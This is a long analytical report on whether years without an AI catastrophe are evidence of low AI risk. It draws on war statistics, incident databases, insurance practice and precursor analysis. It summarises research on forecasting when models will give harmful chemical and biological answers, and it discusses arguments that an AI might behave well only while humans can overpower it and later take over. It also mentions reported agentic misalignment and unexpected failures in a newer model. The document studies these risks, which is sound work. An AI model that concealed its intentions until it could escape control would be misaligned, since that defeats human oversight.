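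Some researchers have tried to learn about giant wars without waiting for another to happen. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how fighting changed from year to year within wars between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, so a ratio of 10 means that deaths rose tenfold. This gave them 1,415 ratios for civil wars and 97 for wars between states, far more data than a count of great wars provides.

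Tenfold increases were about as common as tenfold decreases. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A simple model built from these ratios reproduced the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years after Clauset and colleagues raised the intensity of fighting in the model. Versions without escalation produced too few large wars.

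This is evidence that the long peace did not remove the process by which a small war becomes an enormous one. It is weaker evidence about how often that process will produce an enormous war, because the ratios for wars between states come from only 18 wars, and the model matched the older ones only after an adjustment. It also doesn't show whether nuclear-armed governments would stop a war at a size that no war has reached since 1945.

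### Why the same history gives different verdicts

Much of the dispute arises because Pinker's supporters and critics are often talking about wars of different sizes, so both can cite sound statistics. There is strong evidence that conventional wars of all sizes taken together have begun less often since 1950, and fairly strong evidence of a fall for wars above the median size. There is no clear evidence of a fall for wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths, and no test could yet have found one for world wars.

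Some of the other reasons apply only to war, such as battlefield medicine and which governments counted as states. But anyone interpreting a quiet period has to decide which earlier years were normal, whether the threshold should grow with the population at risk, and whether the date of the supposed change came from the data or from somewhere else. Low statistical power is also a problem outside the study of war. If some new safety practice halved Ana's 10% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, someone counting catastrophes would need about 200 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

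War researchers avoid that wait by studying smaller wars or how wars grow. Both approaches assume that small and large wars have the same causes. A single curve roughly fits two centuries of death tolls, which gives that assumption some support.

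## Are AI harms heavy-tailed?

Estimating a tail exponent, which describes how fast events become rarer as they get larger, requires the size of every event on one scale. War researchers have death tolls covering two centuries, but nobody has a similar list for AI. Public databases hold well over a thousand AI incidents but rarely record how many people died or how much money the victims lost. This report uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Almost every recorded incident falls far below it.

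### How the databases get their cases

Editors build each entry in the AI Incident Database from published reports, mostly news stories, which anyone can submit. The OECD's monitor searches the news media automatically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, adds ratings, and uses a language model to sort the cases into categories. All three depend heavily on what journalists notice, so they are not independent records.

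The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also define incidents differently: the database includes near misses, while the OECD counts only events that led to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) therefore treats the OECD's definition as narrower. But *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) excluded the OECD monitor from its study of 499 incidents partly because it considered the OECD's definition broader.

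Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press-based records against a better source, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly counts from those reports with counts from the press-based AI Incident Database. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect, and allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. In 54% of the months, the database had no self-driving incident, although California's companies reported at least one collision every month. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the database's count rose because of the press coverage.

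The comparison is not quite fair, since the database also covers other states and Tesla's driver-assistance software. But journalists watch self-driving cars more closely than most uses of AI, so coverage of other uses is probably no better. Accidents can easily go unreported in a month when the database records few.

The press is also more likely to cover large events than small ones, which makes the tail of reported harms look too heavy. Suppose that harms follow a power law with tail exponent *a*, and that the chance of a news report rises with size *x* in proportion to *x*^*c*. Reported harms then follow a power law with exponent *a* − *c*. If *a* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5, an event 100 times as large is 10 times as likely to make the news. The reported exponent is then 1, so a tail with a finite average looks like one with an infinite average. If companies hide their largest losses, the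 tail looks too light instead. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for AI.

Editors must also decide what counts as one event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care. An editor could enter this as one enormous incident, which would add an extreme event to the tail, or as a separate incident for each family, which would add many smaller events. Historians face the same problem with the Mongol invasions, but they have death tolls to divide among the events.

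### Ratings from 0 to 5

The MIT tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, so every incident gets 30 ratings from 0 to 5. The scale is *ordinal*, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3, but not by a fixed amount.

A scale like this cannot yield a tail exponent. Suppose each rating is ten times rarer than the one below it. The exponent is 1 if each step up the scale means ten times as much harm, about 2.1 if it means three times as much, and 0.5 if it means a hundred times as much. The same ratings are therefore compatible with a fairly mild tail and with one so heavy that the average harm is infinite.

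The scale also can't distinguish among the most severe harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) prints a few rows of the tracker as examples. One is a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, apparently the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, in which automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down and 189 people died. It is rated 4 for direct physical harm, which leaves only one rating for anything worse, so an accident that killed 500 people and a pandemic that killed 500 million would presumably both get a 5. The tracker also has fields for numbers of people, which would be a better starting point for measuring a tail.

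Abraham and colleagues used a different set of labels for 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025. They rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe. The labels are for impact on national security, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a poor measure of physical harm. So although 96% of the incidents fall in the lowest two groups, this is weak evidence of a light tail. Those groups include a Tesla driver's death in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, while allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software count as substantial.

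They also gave the four labels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, for a total of 180 across all 75 incidents. Relabeling just the two fatal crashes as severe raises the total to about 275, with those crashes making up more than a third of it. The apparent concentration of harm in a few events therefore depends on how two crashes are labeled and on a weight of 50 that the researchers chose themselves.

Some of the recorded harm may not have happened. When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues imagined the worst case and recorded that. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. Their approach suits a catalogue of the kinds of harm AI can do, but it would make any estimate of how large the harms are unreliable.

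### A power law for news coverage

A published power law for AI incidents describes how many news reports each one received. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with 683 million news records and used keyword filters and a language model to find about 265,000 reports of specific AI incidents. Software then grouped reports of the same event, which gave 54,386 incidents. About 30% of incidents had one report, the average was 4.87, and the maximum was 151. The fitted exponent was about 2.53, but the notation doesn't make clear whether this is the tail exponent or the density exponent. If it is the density exponent, the tail exponent is about 1.53.

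The largest incident has suspiciously few reports on either reading of the exponent. About 1,900 incidents (3.5%) had more than 20 reports. If a power law held above 20, the most heavily covered incident would typically have about 400 reports with a tail exponent of 2.53, and about 2,800 with 1.53.

The likely reason is the grouping method. For each report, the software considered only the 150 closest matches from each of two searches, and it added the report to a group only if the report matched every other one already there. When Zhang and colleagues tried a looser rule, one group contained more than 260,000 reports. How heavy this tail is therefore depends largely on how the software decides that two articles are about the same event. Even a perfect fit would describe media attention rather than harm, since a celebrity deepfake can easily get more coverage than a fatal accident.

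### What the concentration study measured

Giudici and colleagues started from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show wealth inequality. A Lorenz *zonoid* extends the curve to several measurements at once, in this case the tracker's direct, indirect and inferred ratings. They applied the zonoid to 1,498 incidents and found that environmental, infrastructure and property harms were the most concentrated.

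The study measured how unevenly the *number of incidents* is spread over the five positive ratings, so a category scores high when nearly all its incidents share one rating. If every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the main index would be 0.462. Environmental harm scored 0.461 because nearly every incident had the same low environmental rating, not because a few terrible incidents accounted for most of the harm. Malicious content had the lowest score, 0.359, although its direct ratings lean furthest towards the severe end. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high score does not by itself indicate greater severity.

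### Would sudden jumps make the tail heavy?

With so little data, some researchers have looked for theoretical reasons to expect a heavy tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, borrows a model from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a condition crosses a critical point. In the model, a quantity α varies at random, and it might represent computing power, a system's autonomy, or the strength of attacks on the system. The system stays safe and the loss is zero while α is below a critical value α_c. If α rises above α_c, the system jumps to a new state at distance *x* from the safe one, and the loss *Y* is proportional to *x*^*p*.

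One version of the model assumes that the jump is largest when α has only just crossed the threshold, with *x* proportional to (α − α_c)^(−*m*). The loss then exceeds a large value *y* only if α lands in a narrow band just above α_c, whose width is proportional to *y*^(−1/(*mp*)). If α is about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, then

P(*Y* > *y*) ∝ *y*^(−1/(*mp*))

which is a power law with tail exponent 1/(*mp*). With *m* at ½ and *p* at 2, the exponent is 1. (Perrier's theorem uses the chance that α lands *beyond* the band. That chance would not shrink towards zero as *y* grows, so only the version with α inside the band works.)

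The other version assumes that the jump *x* grows as α moves further past the threshold α_c, in proportion to (α − α_c)^*m*. A huge loss then requires α to go far beyond α_c, so the loss has a heavy tail only if α does. If α follows a bell curve, *m* is ½, and the loss is the square of the jump, then the tail of the loss is as thin as the bell curve's.

Both versions produce a heavy tail by assuming something close to one, either a jump that becomes infinite at the threshold or a heavy-tailed α. Perrier has no data to support either assumption and treats the meaning of α as an open question. A sudden jump in capability could be very dangerous, but it would not by itself make the harm follow a power law. It would be a reason to distrust extrapolation from small harms, as with dragon-kings, because in this model no loss occurs until the system crosses the threshold.

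### Cyberattacks as a stand-in

Insurers do have dollar figures for cyberattacks. Henderson and colleagues estimated a tail exponent of about 0.74 from insurance claims. If losses from AI-enabled attacks are as heavy-tailed, IBM's average of $6 million per AI-enabled breach probably understates the expected loss.

They may not have the same tail, however. If AI mostly helps more criminals carry out ordinary attacks, the rate rises but the exponent could stay the same. The tail would get heavier if one failure could hurt many victims at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could reach thousands of firms at the same time. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the proposal puts American losses in the tens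 of billions of dollars. Shared software can therefore cause a billion-dollar loss without an attacker or an AI model, but we can't tell from one outage how often AI will cause losses that large. The proposal describes this kind of risk from AI as low or manageable for now and predicts that this will change quickly.

### Insuring a risk without a loss history

The proposal's evidence that AI is becoming safer per use comes from two indexes. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. However, the incident index relies partly on public databases. If journalists can cover only so many stories, the ratio would fall as use grew even if AI became no safer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the work, has a commercial interest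 in AI insurance, but the proposal itself calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

The evidence that the largest losses are growing comes from a series of cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were suing AI companies over deaths.

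More events would raise the record for the largest harm even if the tail stayed the same. With four times as many events, the largest is typically four times as big if the tail exponent is 1, and 6.5 times as big if it is 0.74. The increase from a refund to lost contracts is far greater than that, but the refund was not the worst AI harm of its time, since Uber's test car had killed a pedestrian four years earlier. These cases are therefore weak evidence of a heavier tail, though they are good evidence that people now use chatbots where mistakes do more damage.

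The proposal prices AI insurance without loss tables by multiplying severity, probability and amount of use, as insurers do for other risks. It estimates severity and probability partly from tests. Specialists attack a system to find out how badly it can fail, and ordinary performance tests measure how often it fails in normal use. The known cost of similar human mistakes fills some of the gaps. This method should work reasonably well for everyday losses at a single company. It is much less useful for failures that hit many customers at once, which the proposal treats as the most uncertain part of the price.

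Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a method for disasters that have never happened. They begin with a *compound Poisson process*, in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss:

total loss by time *t* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

Here N(*t*) is the number of events so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An analyst who relied only on a record with no catastrophes would estimate the total loss at zero.

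To avoid this, one team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise gradually uncovers events that nobody had imagined. It can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague disaster may look much less likely once someone spells out every step. The American government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

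Suppose the underwriters decide that an AI scenario would cost $20 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. That scenario adds $40 million to the expected yearly loss. If they choose 1 in 5,000 instead, it adds $4 million. Four years without the event favour the lower probability by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.01, so the record provides almost no check on their judgment.

The shape of the tail is also a modeling choice. In the simplest version of the model, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If the average loss is $10 million, the chance that a given event costs more than $1 billion is exp(−100), which is effectively zero. Under a power law with the same average and a tail exponent of 1.1, that chance is about 1 in 2,200. Carpenter and colleagues start with the simple version and then present a more general one, but an insurer would still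 have to choose the distribution without AI catastrophe data to test it.

Many insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed clauses that have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and others filed their own exclusions, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that regulators have approved more than 80% of these filings. Even so, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that don't mention AI.

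These exclusions do not show that insurers have found a heavy tail. Insurers have good reason to avoid a risk they cannot price, even if the average loss is low, and an even better reason if all their customers might claim at once. The new AI policies will not soon produce the missing data either. Their limits currently reach $50 million, a twentieth of California's damage threshold, so a much larger loss would still appear in the claims records as $50 million or less.

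### Fifteen hundred incidents and no giant?

The lack of an enormous event among the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker would be good evidence against a very heavy tail if all of them were above a fixed size, but most killed nobody. If 50 of them had killed at least one person each, the chance that none killed more than 50 would be about 3% with a tail exponent of 0.7 and about 51% with an exponent of 1.1. That outcome would therefore count against only the heavier tail, with exponent 0.7.

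The tracker's list does not support even that much, because it apparently includes the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. Excluding the crash on the grounds that flight-control software is not AI in the modern sense would mean removing similar entries too, which would leave fewer incidents to argue from.

The case for a heavy tail in AI harms rests mostly on the record of cyber losses and on the number of companies that depend on the same few models. These are good enough reasons to take the possibility seriously when estimating expected harm, but no published AI data support a particular tail exponent.

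## Do safe years with weaker AI systems tell us about stronger ones?

Even a complete list of AI harms would describe only the systems that caused them, and developers replace those systems several times a year. The philosopher Bertrand Russell described the classic example of this problem in 1912, in which a chicken expects food from the farmer every morning until one day he wrings its neck. The farmer was equally likely to feed the chicken whether he planned to keep it as a pet or eat it, so even a long run of feedings was no evidence of which he planned.

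What we can learn from safe years with AI depends on whether the hazard is changing. The *hazard* is the rate of catastrophes at a given moment, given that none has happened yet. Quiet years gradually rule out high rates if the hazard stays constant, but they may rule out very little if it rises.

### When the hazard doubles every year

Suppose the hazard of a catastrophe that meets California's threshold, again with its conditions on conduct, was h in the first year and has doubled every year since. The arithmetic is the same as for AI use that doubles every year. The total hazard over the four quiet years is 15h, so those years rule out values of h above 0.2. The hazard next year, the fifth, would be 16h. If h is 0.2, that means 3.2 expected catastrophes and a 96% chance of at least one. Because the record is compatible with a risk that high, it sets no useful limit on the risk next year.

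The hazard could double in this way even if AI use did not grow, because each new system might be more dangerous than the last.

Waiting longer does not help much. If the rate of catastrophe doubles every year, then after n years without one, the limit for the next year is 3 × 2^n/(2^n − 1), which never falls below 3. The table gives the limit for other rates of change.

| Hazard compared with the year before | Most catastrophes to expect next year, after 4 quiet years | After 20 quiet years |
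|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.1 | about 0.000001 |
| The same | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Double | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Four times | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If better safeguards halve the hazard every year, the same four quiet years support a limit 32 times lower than if the hazard doubles every year. We can't tell from the quiet years which row of the table is right, because the chance of a quiet period depends only on the total hazard over the period, not on how it is spread across the years.

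When people agree on the current hazard, quiet years slightly favour the view that it has been rising. For example, two forecasters might both put the hazard in the fifth year at 10%, with one thinking it was always 10% and the other thinking it doubled every year to get there. Four quiet years had a 67% chance if the hazard was constant and a 91% chance if it was doubling, so someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give doubling a probability of about 58%. Ana could therefore keep most of her 10% for next year by saying that the risk used to be lower. That would be reasonable if she had said so in 2022, rather than thinking of it afterwards as a convenient excuse.

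### How far the systems have moved

Measurements of capability show how much AI systems have changed since the first quiet year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that, on METR's trend, this length roughly quadruples every year. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in four years.

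Reports from 2026 fit that picture. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June, models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In May, OpenAI announced that a model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

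Nobody has shown that the hazard grows in proportion to any of this. If it grew as fast as METR's task lengths, the last row of the table would apply. Even without a figure for the hazard, some quiet years are clearly weaker evidence than others. The model behind ChatGPT in November 2022 could not have carried out a serious cyberattack on its own, so quiet months with that model are almost no evidence about models that can.

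### Running a model and building the next one

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the hazard into two parts. *State hazard* comes from the models that already exist, and it builds up with every month they stay in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model, which may turn out to have unexpected properties. It depends on how much capability developers add, however quickly or slowly they do so. Gan takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and combines the two parts in one formula:

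hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is far more severe than California's threshold requires.

Years without catastrophe are mainly evidence about state hazard at the capability levels that models have already reached. They are also some evidence about step hazard, but only for the steps that developers have already taken, each of them only once. They are not direct evidence about a stronger model. If every developer stopped at today's models, another ten years without catastrophe would be excellent evidence about those models but would leave the danger of the next step almost untested.

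Because safety knowledge (S) multiplies everything else, a dangerous model with good safeguards would produce the same record of safe years as a harmless model with none. The difference matters when the old safeguards do not fit a new model.

Gan works through a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of catastrophe in that time is 75%. The hazard rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, even though each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

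Gan's formulas give about an 85% chance that the first year of this very dangerous period passes without a catastrophe. After such a year, with six months to go, someone who began with the 75% estimate should have lowered it only to about 71%.

Gan says these magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. Gan also assumed that the danger is concentrated at the end, so the scenario does not show that AI risk rises this steeply. It does show that a quiet first year is weak evidence against such a rise.

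The scenario also assumes that safety knowledge gained from weaker models applies fully to stronger ones. If it does, a one-year pause for safety research at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, the same pause cuts the chance only to about 31%.

### What an old record is worth after a change

Engineers have tried to calculate how much safety evidence carries over in simpler cases. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. An assessor wants to be confident that the car fails in at most one summer driving scenario in 1,000. Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most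 one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because dangerous combinations of conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. If the car has also handled 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would add little after that, because the assessor would still be unsure whether summer is worse.

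In that example, the car stayed the same and only the season changed, with good reasons to think summer would be easier. A new AI model is a different system, and the dispute is over whether it is more dangerous than the last one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further and doubts that engineers can use data from earlier versions of machine-learning software to support a reliability claim at all, because nobody can explain well enough how such models work.

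Developers who are unsure whether a system is safe can at least deploy it gradually, so that an early failure does limited damage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company first deploys a few cars and adds more only as they build up a record of safe driving. The method suits dangers that grow with the number of copies deployed, but it offers less protection if a single copy could cause the catastrophe.

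### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Predicting how a model will behave when people use it more is easier than predicting how a new model will behave. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and after release it may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would respond to the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

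A refusal on its own contains little information, so the researchers measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. For a query that the model almost always refuses, this might be one in a million. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

Jones and colleagues estimate those using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and they assume that these scores follow the one called a Gumbel tail. The highest score among n queries should then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

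Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds with a probability of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in queries. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test succeeded more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

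Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all their settings, some of which tested only 100 queries. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low would give false reassurance, and this method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the queries.

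The method depends on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. The line describes the extremes of one population of queries, and there is no reason for the extremes of a different population to lie on it. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the population changes, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may put models to new uses as capabilities improve.

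The forecasts also hold the model fixed, so they can help a developer judge what a test with no observed failures implies for heavier use of the same model, at least up to the hundredfold or thousandfold increases in the experiments. A new model has its own elicitation probabilities, which the developer would have to measure.

### Does the danger grow gradually?

Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks that each new system will be similar enough to the previous one for developers to learn as they go. His post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Barak objects that the book treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single moment. Capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially, and AI passes human level at different times in different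 skills. He expects many accidents of increasing size long before any system could kill everyone, so people would have more than one chance to correct their mistakes, and better AI to help them.

OpenAI has adopted a similar view as policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, and initially withheld its GPT-2 model out of caution. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. The page acknowledges, though, that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

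Leike provides some of the best evidence for this position. Anthropic uses one AI agent to try to make a model misbehave and another model to judge the result. By this measure, each of Anthropic's main releases between May and November 2025 behaved better than the one before, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. One kind of failure, which Leike calls agentic misalignment, fell to essentially zero after fairly simple changes to training. These results are what we would expect if the hazard were falling, although Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on extrapolated trends, even for cars.

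Some researchers have lowered their risk estimates accordingly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and still be fine, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

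### Or does it begin at a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safe years with weaker AIs will not show how a stronger AI will behave once it has a real opportunity to take over. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob might behave well there because the townspeople can still overpower him. An AI that people can safely test is in the same position, since it does not yet have a real chance to take over.

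Their other example is Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* that failure on the "first really dangerous try is fatal". His parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar case with a Ponzi scheme, in which the fact that the promoter promptly repays small sums doesn't prove that he will repay large ones.

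Milder versions of this view are common among people who are pleased with today's models. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models produce. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, says most current models are pretty well aligned, but he expects alignment to get harder. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying that serious problems seem particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because the range of things it could do expands so much.

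Four years without a catastrophe were certain if AI becomes dangerous only above a threshold that no system has reached, and equally certain if AI will never be dangerous. The likelihood ratio between these two views is therefore exactly 1, so the quiet years cannot help anyone choose between them. The quiet years do favour each view over Ana's constant risk of 10% a year, by about 1.5 to 1.

Progress without a disaster can still be informative if the threshold could have been at a level of capability already passed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a fatal threshold somewhere in ten equal steps of capability, with each step equally likely. After four steps without a disaster, the chance that a threshold lies ahead falls to 37.5%. But the chance that the next step crosses it rises from 5% to 6.25%, because fewer possible locations remain. So a record without disasters can make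 a person less worried overall but slightly more worried about the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares would not lower their estimate even this much, since they place the threshold well above today's systems.

### What separates the two positions

Smooth growth in capability does not settle the dispute. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, asks what OpenAI means by "continuous". The question is fair because capability rises without a break in Gan's scenario, yet most of the danger comes in the last three months. One commenter on Barak's post points out that even if AI crosses the gap smoothly, people must still apply lessons from failures they survived to failures they might not survive.

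However, old lessons can still hold when conditions change. Another commenter observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the differences between weak and strong AI would make lessons from weak AI fail. Their analogies illustrate how this could happen but don't establish how likely it is.

Barak complains that their position is "anti empirical", since any good result with current systems comes from before the threshold. The complaint is fair about quiet years, but other evidence could bear on the question. A commenter sympathetic to the book told him that near-zero failure rates on current safety tests would change the commenter's expectations, though probably not their overall view. Leike's results meet that standard for one type of failure. Barak accepts that lessons from today's models might not carry over if superintelligence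 needs a completely different approach, but in that case he would expect it to take longer to arrive.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a more persistent model failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier models had not, and that the company's tests had missed. The earlier models' good record was therefore a poor guide to this one, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the failures did little damage, and OpenAI paused access, corrected the faults it found and added safeguards before restoring limited use, which is how Barak expects progress to go. The episode is good evidence that developers can recover from surprises at the current level of capability, but much weaker evidence that they could recover from a surprise by a system strong enough to stop them from pausing access.

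## What do near misses add to the record?

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can supply some of the data that a record without catastrophes lacks. Here, an event counts as a catastrophe if it reaches the toll set in California's law, whether or not it meets the law's conditions on conduct. A war that began over an AI error, for example, would not meet those conditions but would clearly be a catastrophe.

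### How precursor analysis works

Engineers who study near misses split a catastrophe into an initiating event and the failure of each barrier that should have stopped it:

rate of catastrophe = rate of initiating events × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails, given that the first has failed) × …

They then estimate each factor from data. This is called *precursor analysis*.

Suppose a power plant has run for 50 years without a catastrophe. It has lost its outside electricity ten times, or 0.2 times a year. Its backup generator has failed once in 20 attempts, counting tests as well as real emergencies, and its emergency pump has failed once in 50. If the failures are independent, the rate of catastrophe is 0.2 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 0.0002 a year, which is one in 5,000 years. By the rule of three, the 50 years without a catastrophe could by themselves exclude only rates above 0.06 a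 year, which is 300 times as high.

Suppose the plant loses power an eleventh time. If the generator starts, the estimated rate of initiating events rises by 10%, but the generator's estimated failure chance falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 21, so the estimated rate of catastrophe rises by only about 5%. If the generator fails and the pump works, the generator's estimated failure chance rises to 2 in 21 and the estimated rate of catastrophe doubles, even though this outage also hurts no one.

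A near miss can even lower the estimated rate of catastrophe. Suppose someone estimates that initiating events happen once every ten years, with as much confidence as if they had watched ten in a century, but has no idea whether the single barrier against catastrophe will hold. They put the rate of catastrophe at 0.1 × 1/2, or 5% a year. The next year, an event occurs and the barrier holds. Their estimated rate of events rises slightly, to 0.109 a year, but by Laplace's rule their estimate of the barrier's chance of failing falls to 1/3. Their estimated rate of catastrophe therefore falls to 3.6% a year.

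The method depends on having separate information about the barriers. If we knew only that ten outages in 50 years had caused no catastrophe, the rule of three would exclude a chance of catastrophe above roughly 3 in 10 per outage. At 0.2 outages a year, that gives a limit of 0.06 catastrophes a year, the same as we get from the 50 quiet years alone.

It also matters whether the barriers can fail together. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the plant's emergency generators at once. If one in ten of the generator failures in the example had a cause that also stopped the pump, the rate of catastrophe would be about six times as high.

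### What reactor operators learned

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that reactors suited the method because the law already required operators to report every failure of a safety function, and the NRC's resident inspectors would readily notice if they did not. The first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), reviewed about 19,400 such reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated how often each barrier fails by dividing the observed failures by the number of times operators had tested or needed that barrier.

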